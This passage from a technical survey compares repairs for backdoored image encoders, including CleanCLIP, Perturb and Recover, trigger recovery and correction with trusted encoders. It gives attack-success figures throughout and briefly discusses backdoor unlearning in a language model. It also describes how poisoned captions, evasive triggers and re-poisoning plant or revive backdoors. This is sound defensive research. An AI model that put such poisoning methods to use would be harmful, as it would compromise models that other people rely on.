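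Work outside image encoders supports both points. When the defender has labels, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) repairs a model by stamping the recovered trigger on clean inputs and training the model to give the correct answer. Unlearning the real target's shortcut removed the backdoor, but unlearning a decoy left ASR intact. Under this method, a large, diffuse mask means that the search has probably missed the trigger, and the defender should fine-tune on clean data instead. However, SSL-Cleanse's results with CTRL show that a faint whole-image pattern can sometimes be recovered well enough if the search penalises the pattern's strength instead of its area.

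*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a language model to ignore one of its backdoors also weakened others that the training data did not address, and that the effect grew quickly as the model's exposure to the trigger increased. The paper suggests that a defender could plant a new backdoor and remove it, in the hope of also removing an unknown one. In terms of the formula, a planted trigger guarantees a large e_r, and the defence then depends on how far the two backdoors share weights. Zhang and colleagues' random patterns don't test this idea, because the encoder was never trained to respond to them.

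A recovered pattern can also go out of date. Han, Sun and colleagues blame part of DECREE's failure on the fact that it searches only once, while the encoder stays fixed. As soon as training begins, the encoder changes, and a slightly different pattern may set off what is left of the backdoor. Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *SSL-ABD* (2024), alternate the two steps by treating the repair as a min–max problem. A problem of this kind has the form

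$$\min_{f'}\ \max_{r}\ \ \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,1-\cos\bigl(f(x),\,f'(x\oplus r)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The inner step finds the pattern that currently disturbs the encoder most, and the outer step trains the encoder to resist it by distilling the embeddings. This method reportedly removes the backdoors planted by both the CTRL and SSL-Backdoor attacks.

Zheng and colleagues doubt that this can work well, because a defender who doesn't know the target class will find it hard to simulate the trigger. They give no experimental results for SSL-ABD, and SSLDefender works without knowing the target. But their objection is partly valid for an inner search that only looks for the pattern that disturbs the encoder most. Small patterns can badly disturb clean encoders too, so without some sign of the target, such as stamped images clustering together, the search may find weaknesses that every encoder has instead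 of the backdoor.

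## Repairing large released encoders such as CLIP and DINO

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far on small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel images. Released encoders are larger, take higher-resolution images and are often trained on text as well. Researchers have published several repairs that change the weights of CLIP, the best known of these encoders. For DINO, which is trained on images alone, the main evidence comes from a defence that corrects the embedding and leaves the weights unchanged.

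### Poisoned captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that learn together from photographs and their captions. Take a batch of B pairs, and let φₙ and ψₙ be the embeddings of image n and its caption, both scaled to length 1. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\phi_n^{\mathsf T}\psi_n/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\phi_n^{\mathsf T}\psi_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\phi_n^{\mathsf T}\psi_n/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\phi_k^{\mathsf T}\psi_n/\tau}}\right]$$

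The first term falls as each image becomes more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and the second falls as each caption becomes more similar to its own image than to the other images. Most of the tests below use CLIP to match each photograph to captions such as "a photo of a banana", without a downstream classifier.

An attacker can exploit this link by adding a trigger to some training images and replacing their captions with ones that name the target class. In *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), 75 such pairs among 3 million gave an attack success rate of 95.26%.

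These studies measure accuracy and ASR on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a clean encoder's ASR is close to zero. An ASR of 10% could mean that no backdoor was left on STL-10, which has only 10 classes, but on ImageNet it means that the trigger still works on one image in ten.

### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues pre-trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs with the loss

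$$L_{\mathrm{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\mathrm{SS}}$$

L_SS is a contrastive loss that matches images with heavily altered copies and captions with reworded ones. Because it never compares an image with a caption, it can weaken the link between the trigger and the word "banana". The table averages results over four attacks: a visible patch, a faint pattern blended over the whole image, a slight warping of the image, and a patch placed only on images whose captions already mention bananas.

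| Fine-tuning loss | Accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.9 | 95.5 |
| L_CLIP only | 18.2 | 91.7 |
| L_SS only | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.5 | 7.9 |

Continuing to train CLIP with its own loss hardly affected the backdoor, although continuing with the pre-training loss had removed most of it from small encoders. These results are consistent, because the small encoders' loss compared images with images, as L_SS does, while CLIP's compares images with captions. Training with L_SS alone also damaged the match between images and captions, which reduced accuracy by a third.

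Pre-training with the image-only loss L_SS doesn't prevent a backdoor. When Bansal and colleagues pre-trained on poisoned data with both L_CLIP and L_SS, ASR stayed above 88% for three of the four attacks. CleanCLIP's success may therefore depend on L_SS being new to the encoder. The models in their main repair experiments had all been pre-trained with L_CLIP alone, so those experiments don't show how well the method works on an encoder pre-trained with both losses.

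The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its copy with the blended trigger was 0.19 in the poisoned model, 0.72 after CleanCLIP and 0.80 in a clean model, so the repair undid most but not all of the shift.

An accuracy of 19% is too low for most uses. The CleanCLIP paper also reports a more realistic test on OpenAI's released CLIP ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 59.6%. Fine-tuning this model on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of which carried a trigger patch, produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.6% and an accuracy of 58.4%. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs then reduced ASR to 17% and accuracy to 57%.

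### The clean pairs it takes

Fine-tuning for ten epochs on 100,000 pairs processes one million pairs, about half a percent of the 192 million processed in the original 64 epochs of pre-training, though each fine-tuning step takes more computation because of the extra copies. The clean set is harder to obtain than the computing power. It is 3.3% of the pre-training data, close to the share in the studies of small encoders, but it contains 100,000 captioned images instead of 2,000, too many for one person to check quickly.

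Smaller sets were much less effective against patches. The visible patch had an ASR of 53.00% with 10,000 pairs and 50.32% with 50,000, compared with 10.46% with the full 100,000. Blended and warped triggers largely stopped working even with 10,000 pairs. Accuracy barely depended on the size of the set, whereas in distillation accuracy fell first as the set shrank and the backdoor hardly returned.

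The pairs can come from another source, such as COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. With 100,000 COCO pairs, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 9.76%, but accuracy fell from 18.9% to 15.1%.

A developer with labels can also use supervised training. Training CLIP's image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs cut ASR to 0.17% or less for all four attacks and raised accuracy to about 41%. CTRL had survived similar training on CIFAR-10, so this may not work against every attack. The training also adapts the encoder to one task, and with only 5,000 labelled photographs, accuracy on that task was about 12%.

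### Triggers that CleanCLIP misses

CleanCLIP alters images heavily, including by changing colour and contrast in ways that resemble noise. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) suspected that CleanCLIP works mainly on triggers that these alterations disrupt. They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP models with one-pixel coloured stripes, faint triangles and the red word "Watermarked" instead of the usual random-noise triggers.

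After CleanCLIP fine-tuning, a striped-patch trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.3% on a ResNet-50. Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss, L_SS, lowered accuracy but left ASR about the same. Adding stripes to the augmentations let CleanCLIP remove a striped trigger, but it still failed on the text trigger. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on having included the right augmentation.

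### Perturb and Recover

Their own method, PAR, uses no heavy alterations. It pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model and uses the CLIP loss on clean pairs to restore performance. If φ_P is the poisoned image encoder, the distance for a batch is

$$S_\phi=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\|\phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\|^2=2-\frac{2}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\cos\bigl(\phi(x_n),\phi_P(x_n)\bigr)$$

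S_ψ is the same distance for the text encoder. With a threshold c, the full loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{PAR}}=L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[S_\phi\le c]\,S_\phi+\mathbb{1}[S_\psi\le c]\,S_\psi\Bigr)$$

Each distance counts only until it passes c, after which training only recovers accuracy. Singh and colleagues set c to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the repaired encoder has to turn the embedding of an ordinary image by slightly more than a right angle on average.

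A model can satisfy this objective and still have a backdoor. Applying the same rotation Q to all image and text embeddings leaves the CLIP loss unchanged, because (Qφ)ᵀ(Qψ) = φᵀψ. A poisoned model rotated far enough would therefore satisfy the whole objective, and its triggered images would still be classified as "banana". The backdoor must disappear because of the training process. In the first epochs, the learning rate is high, the CLIP loss rises sharply, and the attack success rate falls as the embeddings move. The model then relearns from clean pairs only.

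The shift is also large enough that a classifier trained on the old embeddings would no longer fit the repaired encoder, so its owner would have to retrain it.

Both repairs used 250,000 clean pairs. For PAR, this was 1/1,600 the size of CLIP's original training set, and training lasted ten epochs. Singh and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes 100 to 1,000 times less compute than training from scratch. The table gives the remaining ASR, in percent, on a ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

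| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 62.3 | 42.4 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Noise over whole image | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Stripes over whole image | 61.8 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Triangles over whole image | 48.7 | 10.3 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| "Watermarked" text | 42.4 | 18.1 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
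| BadCLIP | 40.1 | 30.4 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

BadCLIP optimises its patch on the model under attack. PAR has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the other method in every row, at about the same accuracy. Both methods reduced accuracy by four to five points, from about 58% on the ResNet-50 and 59% on the transformer. But half of the striped-patch attacks still worked on the transformer after PAR. A higher threshold would lower ASR further but also reduce accuracy more.

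Whether a repair appears to work also depends on the task used to test it. Singh and colleagues measured how often the target caption was among the five that the model retrieved for a triggered COCO image. For the triangle trigger on ViT-B/32, this happened for 91.5% of images after PAR, although ASR on ImageNet was only 15.9%. Appearing in the top five is easier than ranking first, but unless the 91.5% is a misprint, the repaired encoder still places triggered images close to the target caption.

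They also replaced the real clean pairs with synthetic ones, with images from a text-to-image model. On ViT-B/32 with the striped patch, 250,000 synthetic pairs reduced ASR to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real pairs, but accuracy was also lower, at 50.0% compared with 54.4%. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, ASR was 3.7% and accuracy 48.0%. Synthetic data removes the need to find trustworthy pairs, but some of the extra backdoor removal probably comes from disturbing the encoder more.

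The PAR paper tests its method against an attacker who knows about it by poisoning a repaired model again and repairing it a second time. The second repair worked, but the trigger was the whole-image stripes, one of those PAR removes most easily, so the test is weak evidence that a second repair would also remove the striped patch.

In all of these experiments, the attacker added the backdoor to a pre-trained CLIP model by fine-tuning it for five epochs on roughly 400,000 image-text pairs. A backdoor learned throughout pre-training on 400 million pairs might be harder to remove. Bansal and colleagues poisoned models from the start of pre-training, but trained them on only 3 million pairs.

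### Recovering a trigger for CLIP

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) also applies trigger recovery to CLIP, but only to prompt-tuned models, in which a developer adapts CLIP to a task by learning the text prompts instead of writing them. Like Neural Cleanse, the method searches for a pattern for each class and picks the most anomalous one. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled clean images stamped with that pattern reduced ASR to below 10%, but this requires labels and repairs the model for only one task.

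### Correcting the embedding with trusted encoders

A user can also handle triggered images as they arrive, without changing the encoder's weights. A 2026 defence compares the suspect encoder with other encoders that the user trusts. It relies on the hypothesis that large encoders trained separately come to represent images in compatible ways. If so, the trusted encoders' embeddings of an image can be used to predict which embeddings the suspect encoder is likely to produce. If a trigger makes the suspect encoder embed a picture of a truck near pictures of bananas, that embedding will be inconsistent with the trusted encoders' embeddings of the same picture.

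For detection, a network learns to tell matched embeddings, which come from the same image, from mismatched ones. For correction, a second network learns to remove noise. Let z be the suspect encoder's embedding of a clean image, r the trusted encoders' embeddings of it, ε random noise and σ its strength. Leaving out a weight that depends on σ, the network D minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|D(z+\sigma\epsilon,\;r,\;\sigma)-z\bigr\|^2$$

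The best possible D returns the average of the clean embeddings consistent with both the noisy input and r. When the noise is strong, the noisy input contains little information, so D has to rely on r. At inference, the program applies D repeatedly over 20 steps to produce a corrected embedding.

The researchers used two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP 2, and trained the correction network for five epochs on part of ImageNet. They tested it on a DINO ViT-B/16 with seven kinds of backdoor, including BadEncoder, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. Han, Song and colleagues had failed to plant a working backdoor in a vision transformer, but these attacks had an average ASR of 99.18%. Correction reduced the average to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. The correction was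 least effective against Noisy-Alignment, which kept an ASR of about 18%.

On a CLIP ViT-B/16 with two kinds of backdoor, one of them BadCLIP, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 0.00%. Accuracy was 64.03% on ordinary images and 54.80% on triggered ones. Without the defence, the backdoored CLIP models scored only 47 to 50% on ordinary images in a smaller test, so much of the corrected embedding's quality probably comes from the trusted encoders.

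In a supporting experiment, the researchers used four trusted encoders and let the attacker control some of them. In every combination, accuracy on ordinary and triggered inputs differed by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the suspect encoder's output hardly mattered. The results did depend on which trusted encoders were compromised. With only SigLIP 2 compromised, the attack success rate (ASR) was 25.7% and accuracy fell from 62.5% to about 32%, while compromising any one of the other three left ASR at 0.0%. With both SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 compromised, ASR was 70.3%.

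Someone who already has trusted encoders of similar quality could use them instead of the suspect one. The correction makes more sense when other software already depends on the suspect encoder's embeddings, or when the encoder runs on someone else's server and the user can't change its weights. The researchers compared the correction with five other inference-time defences, but not with any method that repairs the weights. PAR left BadCLIP with an attack success rate of 18.2%, but on a different transformer, so the comparison is only rough.

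### Lowering ASR without restoring the image

The same researchers tried a simpler correction that uses no trusted encoder. DeDe, a detector, trains a decoder to fill in the hidden parts of an image from its visible parts and its embedding. A poor reconstruction suggests that the embedding doesn't belong to the image. They froze the decoder and adjusted the embedding z of each suspicious image to improve the reconstruction, by minimising

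$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\bigl\|M\odot\bigl(x-g(x_{\mathrm{vis}},z)\bigr)\bigr\|^2\right]$$

where M marks the hidden pixels, x_vis is the visible part of the image x, and g is the decoder.

On a DINO encoder attacked with BadEncoder, 100 steps at a learning rate of 1 reduced ASR from 100% to 22.5%, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 88.4% to 47.4%. Stronger settings brought ASR to zero and accuracy to about 1% or less. The adjustment moved triggered images away from the target class but not back to their own. The classifier labelled at most 0.20% of them correctly on DINO, where random guessing would give 0.1%, and at most 1.7% on CLIP.

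The decoder's error can show that an embedding is wrong, but not what it should be. The trusted encoders provide that information because they have processed the same image, and any backdoors they have respond to different triggers.

### Flagging or cleaning the image

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstruction only to flag triggered images. It fine-tunes an image generator to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's embedding, then uses DINOv2 to compare the picture's content with that of the original image. A triggered photo of a truck is flagged if its embedding produces a banana, but the user still has no correct embedding for the photo.

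*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) changes the image before it reaches the encoder. It blurs the image to break up any trigger, then restores it with an image generator guided by a separate tagging model's descriptions of its content. The CLIP test uses a different attack, also called BadCLIP, that works through learned prompts, so the results can't be compared with those for PAR.

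## What remains after repair, and what decides it

The studies of repairs for CLIP and DINO used attacks and tasks that the studies of small encoders did not, so the backdoors left after repair can be compared only among the small encoders. The studies of fine-tuning, distillation, MIMIC, SSL-Cleanse and SSLDefender have one attack in common, SSL-Backdoor, which plants triggered images in the pre-training data.

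### Five repairs against SSL-Backdoor

Every encoder in the table is a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy and ASR in percent, before and after repair. "Distillation" refers to the warm-up student with a fine-tuned teacher, and "raised" means the researchers increased the attack's poisoning rate.

| Repair | Study | Attack | Clean images | Pre-training | Task | Accuracy | ASR |
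|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Han, Song and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor, raised | 5% | SimCLR | STL-10 | 72.99 → 69.23 | 37.94 → 13.01 |
| Fine-tuning | Han, Sun and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor, raised | 4% | Contrastive | STL-10 | 73.48 → 71.52 | 36.84 → 19.48 |
| Fine-tuning | Zhang and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor | 5%, from test set | BYOL | CIFAR-10 | 89.40 → 40.57 | 30.93 → 9.49 |
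| Distillation | Han, Song and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor, raised | 5% | SimCLR | STL-10 | 72.99 → 67.27 | 37.94 → 11.41 |
| MIMIC | Han, Sun and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor, raised | 4% | Contrastive | STL-10 | 73.48 → 75.12 | 36.84 → 10.35 |
| SSL-Cleanse | Zheng and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor | 10% | BYOL | STL-10 | 77.53 → 75.04 | 36.55 → 1.84 |
| SSL-Cleanse | Zheng and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor | 10% | BYOL | CIFAR-10 | 83.42 → 82.14 | 48.32 → 1.14 |
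| SSLDefender | Zhang and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor | 5%, from test set | BYOL | CIFAR-10 | 89.40 → 87.42 | 30.93 → 2.09 |

SSL-Cleanse and SSLDefender leave the lowest ASR, and MIMIC is the only repair that raised accuracy. The five STL-10 rows have nearly equal ASRs before repair, but they aren't directly comparable because the studies didn't run the same attack. Han and colleagues changed the default poisoning rate in both of their papers and say they "migrated" more than half of the downstream target class to plant the backdoor. This seems to mean they put triggered images from the later task, such as priority signs, into the pre-training data. That would explain how an encoder trained on animals and vehicles could link a trigger to a traffic sign. Zheng and colleagues describe using a CIFAR-10 class, the airplane, as the target. On GTSRB their attack had an ASR of 38.28% before repair,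 compared with 66 to 68% in the other two papers.

For CIFAR-10 encoders, the ASR before repair ranges across tasks from 22.06%, for one of Zhang and colleagues' MoCo encoders, to 81.97%, for Han, Song and colleagues' SVHN classifier. Repairs are hard to tell apart when the attack is weak. Han, Sun and colleagues tested eight repairs on an STL-10 encoder with CIFAR-10 as the task, where SSL-Backdoor reached an ASR of only 20.07% and about 10% would be normal without a backdoor. All eight repairs left an ASR between 9.48% and 14.02%. With a CIFAR-10 encoder and SVHN as the task, the ASR was 80.03% before repair and between 12.14% and 39.85% after the same eight repairs.

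MIMIC's 10.35% attack success rate on STL-10 includes triggered images of the target class, which SSL-Cleanse's 1.84% leaves out. If MIMIC's classifier labels 75% of those images correctly, it puts 3.2% of the other triggered images in the target class. If it labels all of them correctly, that figure falls to 0.4%. SSL-Cleanse's 1.84% lies between these figures, so the two repairs may be equally good on this task.

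How a paper counts successful attacks can make a large difference when there are few classes. *Poison-then-Hide* reports a stricter "flip rate" beside the usual ASR. The flip rate counts only images from outside the target class that the classifier gives a non-target label without the trigger and the target label with it. On a medical task with two classes, tumour and no tumour, one older attack scored 57.02% on ASR and 1.89% on the flip rate.

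Fine-tuning is a poor shared baseline for comparing methods across the papers. It lowered accuracy by 49 points in Zhang and colleagues' study but by only two to four points in the other two studies that report it, and Zheng and colleagues give no fine-tuning result. Results for neural attention distillation (NAD) also vary. On a CIFAR-10 encoder backdoored with BadEncoder, with STL-10 as the task, NAD left 71.92% accuracy and 24.37% ASR in Han, Song and colleagues' study, 69.86% and 15.90% in Han, Sun and colleagues', and 60.43% and 9.22% in Zhang and colleagues'. These gaps between studies are as large as those between different methods.

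Comparisons within a paper are safer than comparisons across papers. On STL-10 after the SSL-Backdoor attack, MIMIC's ASR was 9.1 points lower than fine-tuning's and its accuracy was 3.6 points higher. Distillation's ASR was 1.6 points lower than fine-tuning's, but its accuracy was also 2.0 points lower.

### Larger triggers

Han, Song and colleagues tested BadEncoder's white square on CIFAR-10 encoders at widths of 3, 5, 10 and 15 pixels. With STL-10 as the task, they report that distillation removed the backdoor completely for squares up to 10 pixels wide. That fits the 12.23% ASR of their warm-up student, which was lower than the 24.37% left by plain NAD. With the 15-pixel square, ASR after distillation was 36.27%. Even if the classifier labelled every triggered truck correctly, it also labelled at least 29% of the other triggered images "truck".

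A 15-pixel square covers 22% of a 32-by-32 image, compared with 10% for the default 10-pixel square. Han, Song and colleagues conclude that a backdoor with such a large trigger is too strong to remove. But some of the 36.27% may not come from the backdoor, because a blank area that large could also cause errors in a clean encoder. Jia and colleagues report 10.38% for a clean encoder on STL-10 with the 10-pixel square, and nobody reports a figure for the larger one.

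On GTSRB, distillation worked at every trigger size. Han, Song and colleagues suggest that traffic signs are simple enough for distillation to separate useful features from the backdoor. But a large square trigger hides much of the sign, so a low ASR may only mean the classifier no longer recognises the signs.

MIMIC was tested only on triggers up to 10 pixels wide, so its results don't cover the size at which distillation failed. Zhang and colleagues set the trigger size to 20% for their attacks. If this means 20% of the image's area, the patch was about 14 pixels wide, and SSLDefender removed a backdoor similar to the one that distillation failed to remove, leaving an ASR of 3.06% on STL-10. If it means 20% of the image's width, the patch was about six pixels wide.

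### Stronger attacks and harder ones

An attack with a high ASR before repair is not necessarily hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks on nine combinations of pre-training method and dataset. The table gives the average ASR, in percent, before and after SSLDefender. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, like SSL-Backdoor, poison only the training data.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
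|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 98.1 | 1.7 |
| CorruptEncoder | 41.7 | 1.5 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 33.6 | 4.1 |
| SSL-Backdoor | 31.2 | 5.3 |

The two weakest attacks left the most backdoor behavior after repair. Zhang and colleagues argue that BadEncoder manipulates a clean encoder so aggressively that the result is fragile, and a few clean images can undo it. This pattern may be specific to their repair method, because with Han, Song and colleagues' warm-up student, the average ASR after repair, excluding SVHN, was 8.6% for BadEncoder and 6.8% for SSL-Backdoor.

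Unexpectedly, backdoors can also be harder to remove when the attacker has poisoned less data. As Zhang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned data, the undefended encoders' ASR increased, but SSLDefender worked better at high shares than at shares of 7% or less. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that fine-tuning became an unreliable defense for ordinary classifiers when the attacker had poisoned only a small part of the training data. Han and colleagues chose the higher poisoning rate in their two papers to make SSL-Backdoor stronger, but it may also have made the backdoor easier to remove.

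Han, Song and colleagues also tried distillation against CTRL and two newer attacks, DRUPE and BLTO. DRUPE makes triggered images hard to detect by keeping their embeddings statistically close to those of ordinary images.

| Attack | ASR before distillation (%) | ASR after distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 44.05 | 9.68 |
| DRUPE | 76.68 | 11.37 |
| BLTO | 52.45 | 40.95 |

DRUPE's camouflage gave it little protection from distillation, which doesn't need to find the triggered images. BLTO kept more than three quarters of its ASR. Han, Song and colleagues argue that BLTO's backdoor is entangled with normal features. Because BLTO optimises the trigger and the features together, the encoder would represent the trigger with the same features it uses for ordinary image content, and a student that learns those features would learn the backdoor too.

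They didn't test this explanation. A test would measure how much the features of triggered and clean images overlap under each attack and whether that overlap predicts the ASR after distillation. They propose, as future work, a distillation method that keeps the two kinds of features apart. *Feature Shift Tuning* offers indirect support from classifiers. When fine-tuning failed at low poisoning rates, triggered images lay among clean images of the target class in plots of the model's features. Concentrating the training on the feature layers separated the two groups and lowered ASR by 77.70% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Reinitializing only the final layer moved the features less and lowered ASR by 35.61%.

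CTRL complicates the entanglement explanation. Li and colleagues found that CTRL also mixes triggered images with the target class, yet distillation reduced its ASR to 9.68%. Entanglement would have to be much stronger under BLTO to explain the difference.

Alternatively, BLTO's trigger may not need a backdoor. A pattern optimised to resemble a class may push images towards that class in any encoder trained on similar data, including a clean one. Distillation could then remove the whole backdoor and still leave ASR high. Testing BLTO's triggered images on a clean encoder would settle this, and would be much easier than measuring entanglement.

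Han, Sun and colleagues designed an attack to evade MIMIC by making ordinary and backdoor features similar in mutual information. However, its attack success rate was only 33.29%, and MIMIC reduced it to 11.88%.

### The size and purity of the clean set

Han, Sun and colleagues varied MIMIC's clean set from 1% to 5% of CIFAR-10 (500 to 2,500 images), with STL-10 as the downstream task. Accuracy rose and ASR fell steadily as the set grew. Han, Song and colleagues had earlier found that a larger clean set also raised accuracy for their distillation method, but they found no trend in ASR.

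SSLDefender seems to need fewer images. With a 1% clean set, it reduced BadEncoder's ASR to 0.8% and left the ASR of the other attacks below 10%. If the 1% refers to the CIFAR-10 test set, that was only 100 images. The usual 5% set gave a higher ASR of 1.89%, but the difference is probably chance, since ASR after repair ranged from 0.68% to 1.89% when only the batch size changed. Zhang and colleagues' plots for STL-10 are doubtful because the accuracy scale runs from 84% to 89%, as in the CIFAR-10 plot, while their main results give about 73% to 75% for BYOL encoders trained on STL-10.

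SSL-Cleanse misses more backdoors when the clean set shrinks, but the effect is smaller on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. Against CTRL with BYOL, it detected 43 of 50 ImageNet-100 encoders with 10% of the data and 38 with 5%. It also detected 38 CIFAR-10 encoders with 10% of the data. Since 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images and 5% of ImageNet-100 is about 6,350, the number of clean images may matter more than the percentage, though this is only one pair of results.

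Clean images that match the pre-training data are harder to find for large encoders. Zhang and colleagues applied SSLDefender to the backdoored CLIP image encoder released with BadEncoder. On STL-10, ASR fell from 99.85% to 1.53%, but accuracy also fell, from 96.56% to 89.62%. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on GTSRB and 3.9 on SVHN. When SSLDefender was applied to a CIFAR-10 encoder, accuracy on STL-10 barely changed. CLIP was trained on 400 million varied images, and a few hundred or thousand images from a standard test set probably cover only a small part of what it learned.

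All these repairs assume that the clean set contains no poisoned images. Han, Sun and colleagues poisoned part of MIMIC's clean set and report that MIMIC still reduced ASR when 25% of the images were poisoned, which would be 500 of the usual 2,000.

That is surprising, because one part of MIMIC's loss trains the student to copy the teacher's embedding of every image in the set. The backdoored teacher embeds a triggered image like the target class, so the student should learn to do the same. The attention loss may outweigh this effect, as it does in the ordinary version of MIMIC. The poisoned images may also have come only from the target class, in which case copying the teacher would do less to teach the student to embed triggered images of other classes like the target class. "Reduced" is also a weak claim, since the ASR before repair may have been close to 100%.

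The other repairs have similar weaknesses. SSL-Cleanse uses the suspect encoder's embeddings of clean images as its targets, so a triggered image among them would give it a wrong target. Fine-tuning with a contrastive loss on triggered images from one class would repeat part of the original SSL-Backdoor attack. A person checking the images could easily spot a white square, but not CTRL's faint colour pattern.

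### Whether the backdoor comes back

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the trigger doesn't work now, but the encoder may still contain traces of the backdoor that later training can revive. Researchers have studied this mainly in ordinary classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used several methods to repair classifiers with four kinds of backdoor, then trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images. A few of these images carried the trigger and the attacker's label, numbering less than 1% of the triggered images in the original training data.

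The backdoor came back quickly with extra training after every practical repair. Classifiers repaired by adversarial neuron pruning returned to an attack success rate (ASR) of about 82% on average, and those repaired by feature shift tuning to about 85%. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same training images, so the repaired ones must have kept some trace of it. Min and colleagues also repaired backdoored classifiers by training them on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, and these kept a low ASR after the extra training. This repair requires knowing the trigger, but it shows that a lasting repair is possible.

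Min and colleagues explain the difference by the distance between the repaired and backdoored weights. Let θ_b be the backdoored weights and θ the repaired ones. The models on the straight line between them are

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta+t\,\theta_b,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

If the backdoor reappears at a small t, close to the repaired model θ on the line between it and the backdoored model, a little training can bring the backdoor back. Repair with the real trigger moved the weights further from the backdoored model along this line. Path-Aware Minimization, proposed in the same paper, tries to do the same without the real trigger. It recovers an approximate trigger, calculates the gradient of the repair loss at an interpolated model θ(t), and applies that gradient to θ, so the repair also has to work at some distance from θ. The method reportedly keeps ASR low after the extra training and preserves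 accuracy.

Retraining requires access to the model's weights, so Min and colleagues also looked for an attack that only queries the repaired model. They trained a small network to add faint changes to an image so that the repaired model would respond as its retrained version did. Their first attempt also fooled clean models, which means it exploited a general weakness rather than the old backdoor, so they had to add a penalty to prevent this. The BLTO result lacks a similar check against a clean encoder.

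*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* also studied how easily an attacker can put the same backdoor back into a repaired classifier. Almost every defence made the model more vulnerable to this. When 0.1% of the new training images were poisoned, three epochs raised ASR to 76.3% after the ABL defence, but to only 2.3% after super-fine-tuning, the variant the paper proposes. Different poisoning rates reduce the apparent conflict with Min and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, their limit allows up to 25 triggered images among the 1,000, which is 25 times the 0.1% share used here.

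For encoders, the studies of distillation, MIMIC, SSL-Cleanse and SSLDefender measured ASR after repair but did not then train the repaired encoder on triggered images. Relearning the backdoor is a realistic risk with SSL-Backdoor because the poisoned images may still be on the web, and a developer who continues pre-training the encoder could collect them again. If Min and colleagues' explanation also holds for encoders, repairs that start from the backdoored weights, including fine-tuning, SSL-Cleanse and SSLDefender, should be the most vulnerable. A student with random initial weights starts far from the backdoored encoder, so it should behave more like a clean model, unless it has learned the backdoor from its teacher.

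*Poison-then-Hide* found that standard defences, including MIMIC, do not reliably remove a dormant backdoor from an encoder, and that the backdoor can reappear after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images.

### What a repair costs

Repairing a small encoder takes minutes. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, SSLDefender's trigger search and 100 epochs of unlearning together took about three times as long as 100 epochs of fine-tuning. The mutual-information term in that search accounted for only about nine seconds. SSLDefender used 3.2 GB of graphics memory, about twice as much as fine-tuning and nearly the same as retraining.

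Zhang and colleagues report that SSLDefender is nearly ten times faster than retraining, but they compare 100 epochs of each. With all 500 epochs of unlearning, the repair takes about ten minutes. At the speed they measured, retraining for 300 epochs, as in Han, Song and colleagues' pre-training, would take 80 minutes, and the 1,000 epochs that Jia and colleagues used would take four and a half hours. The full repair is therefore 8 to 26 times faster than retraining.

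Neither paper by Han and colleagues gives running times. The distillation that Han, Song and colleagues recommend probably takes longer than fine-tuning, because it requires fine-tuning the teacher and warming up the student first.

Detection took about 20 of the 27 minutes that SSL-Cleanse needed on ImageNet-100. It searches each cluster separately, so the time should grow with the number of clusters. If the growth is proportional, detection would take over three hours with 1,000 clusters instead of 100.

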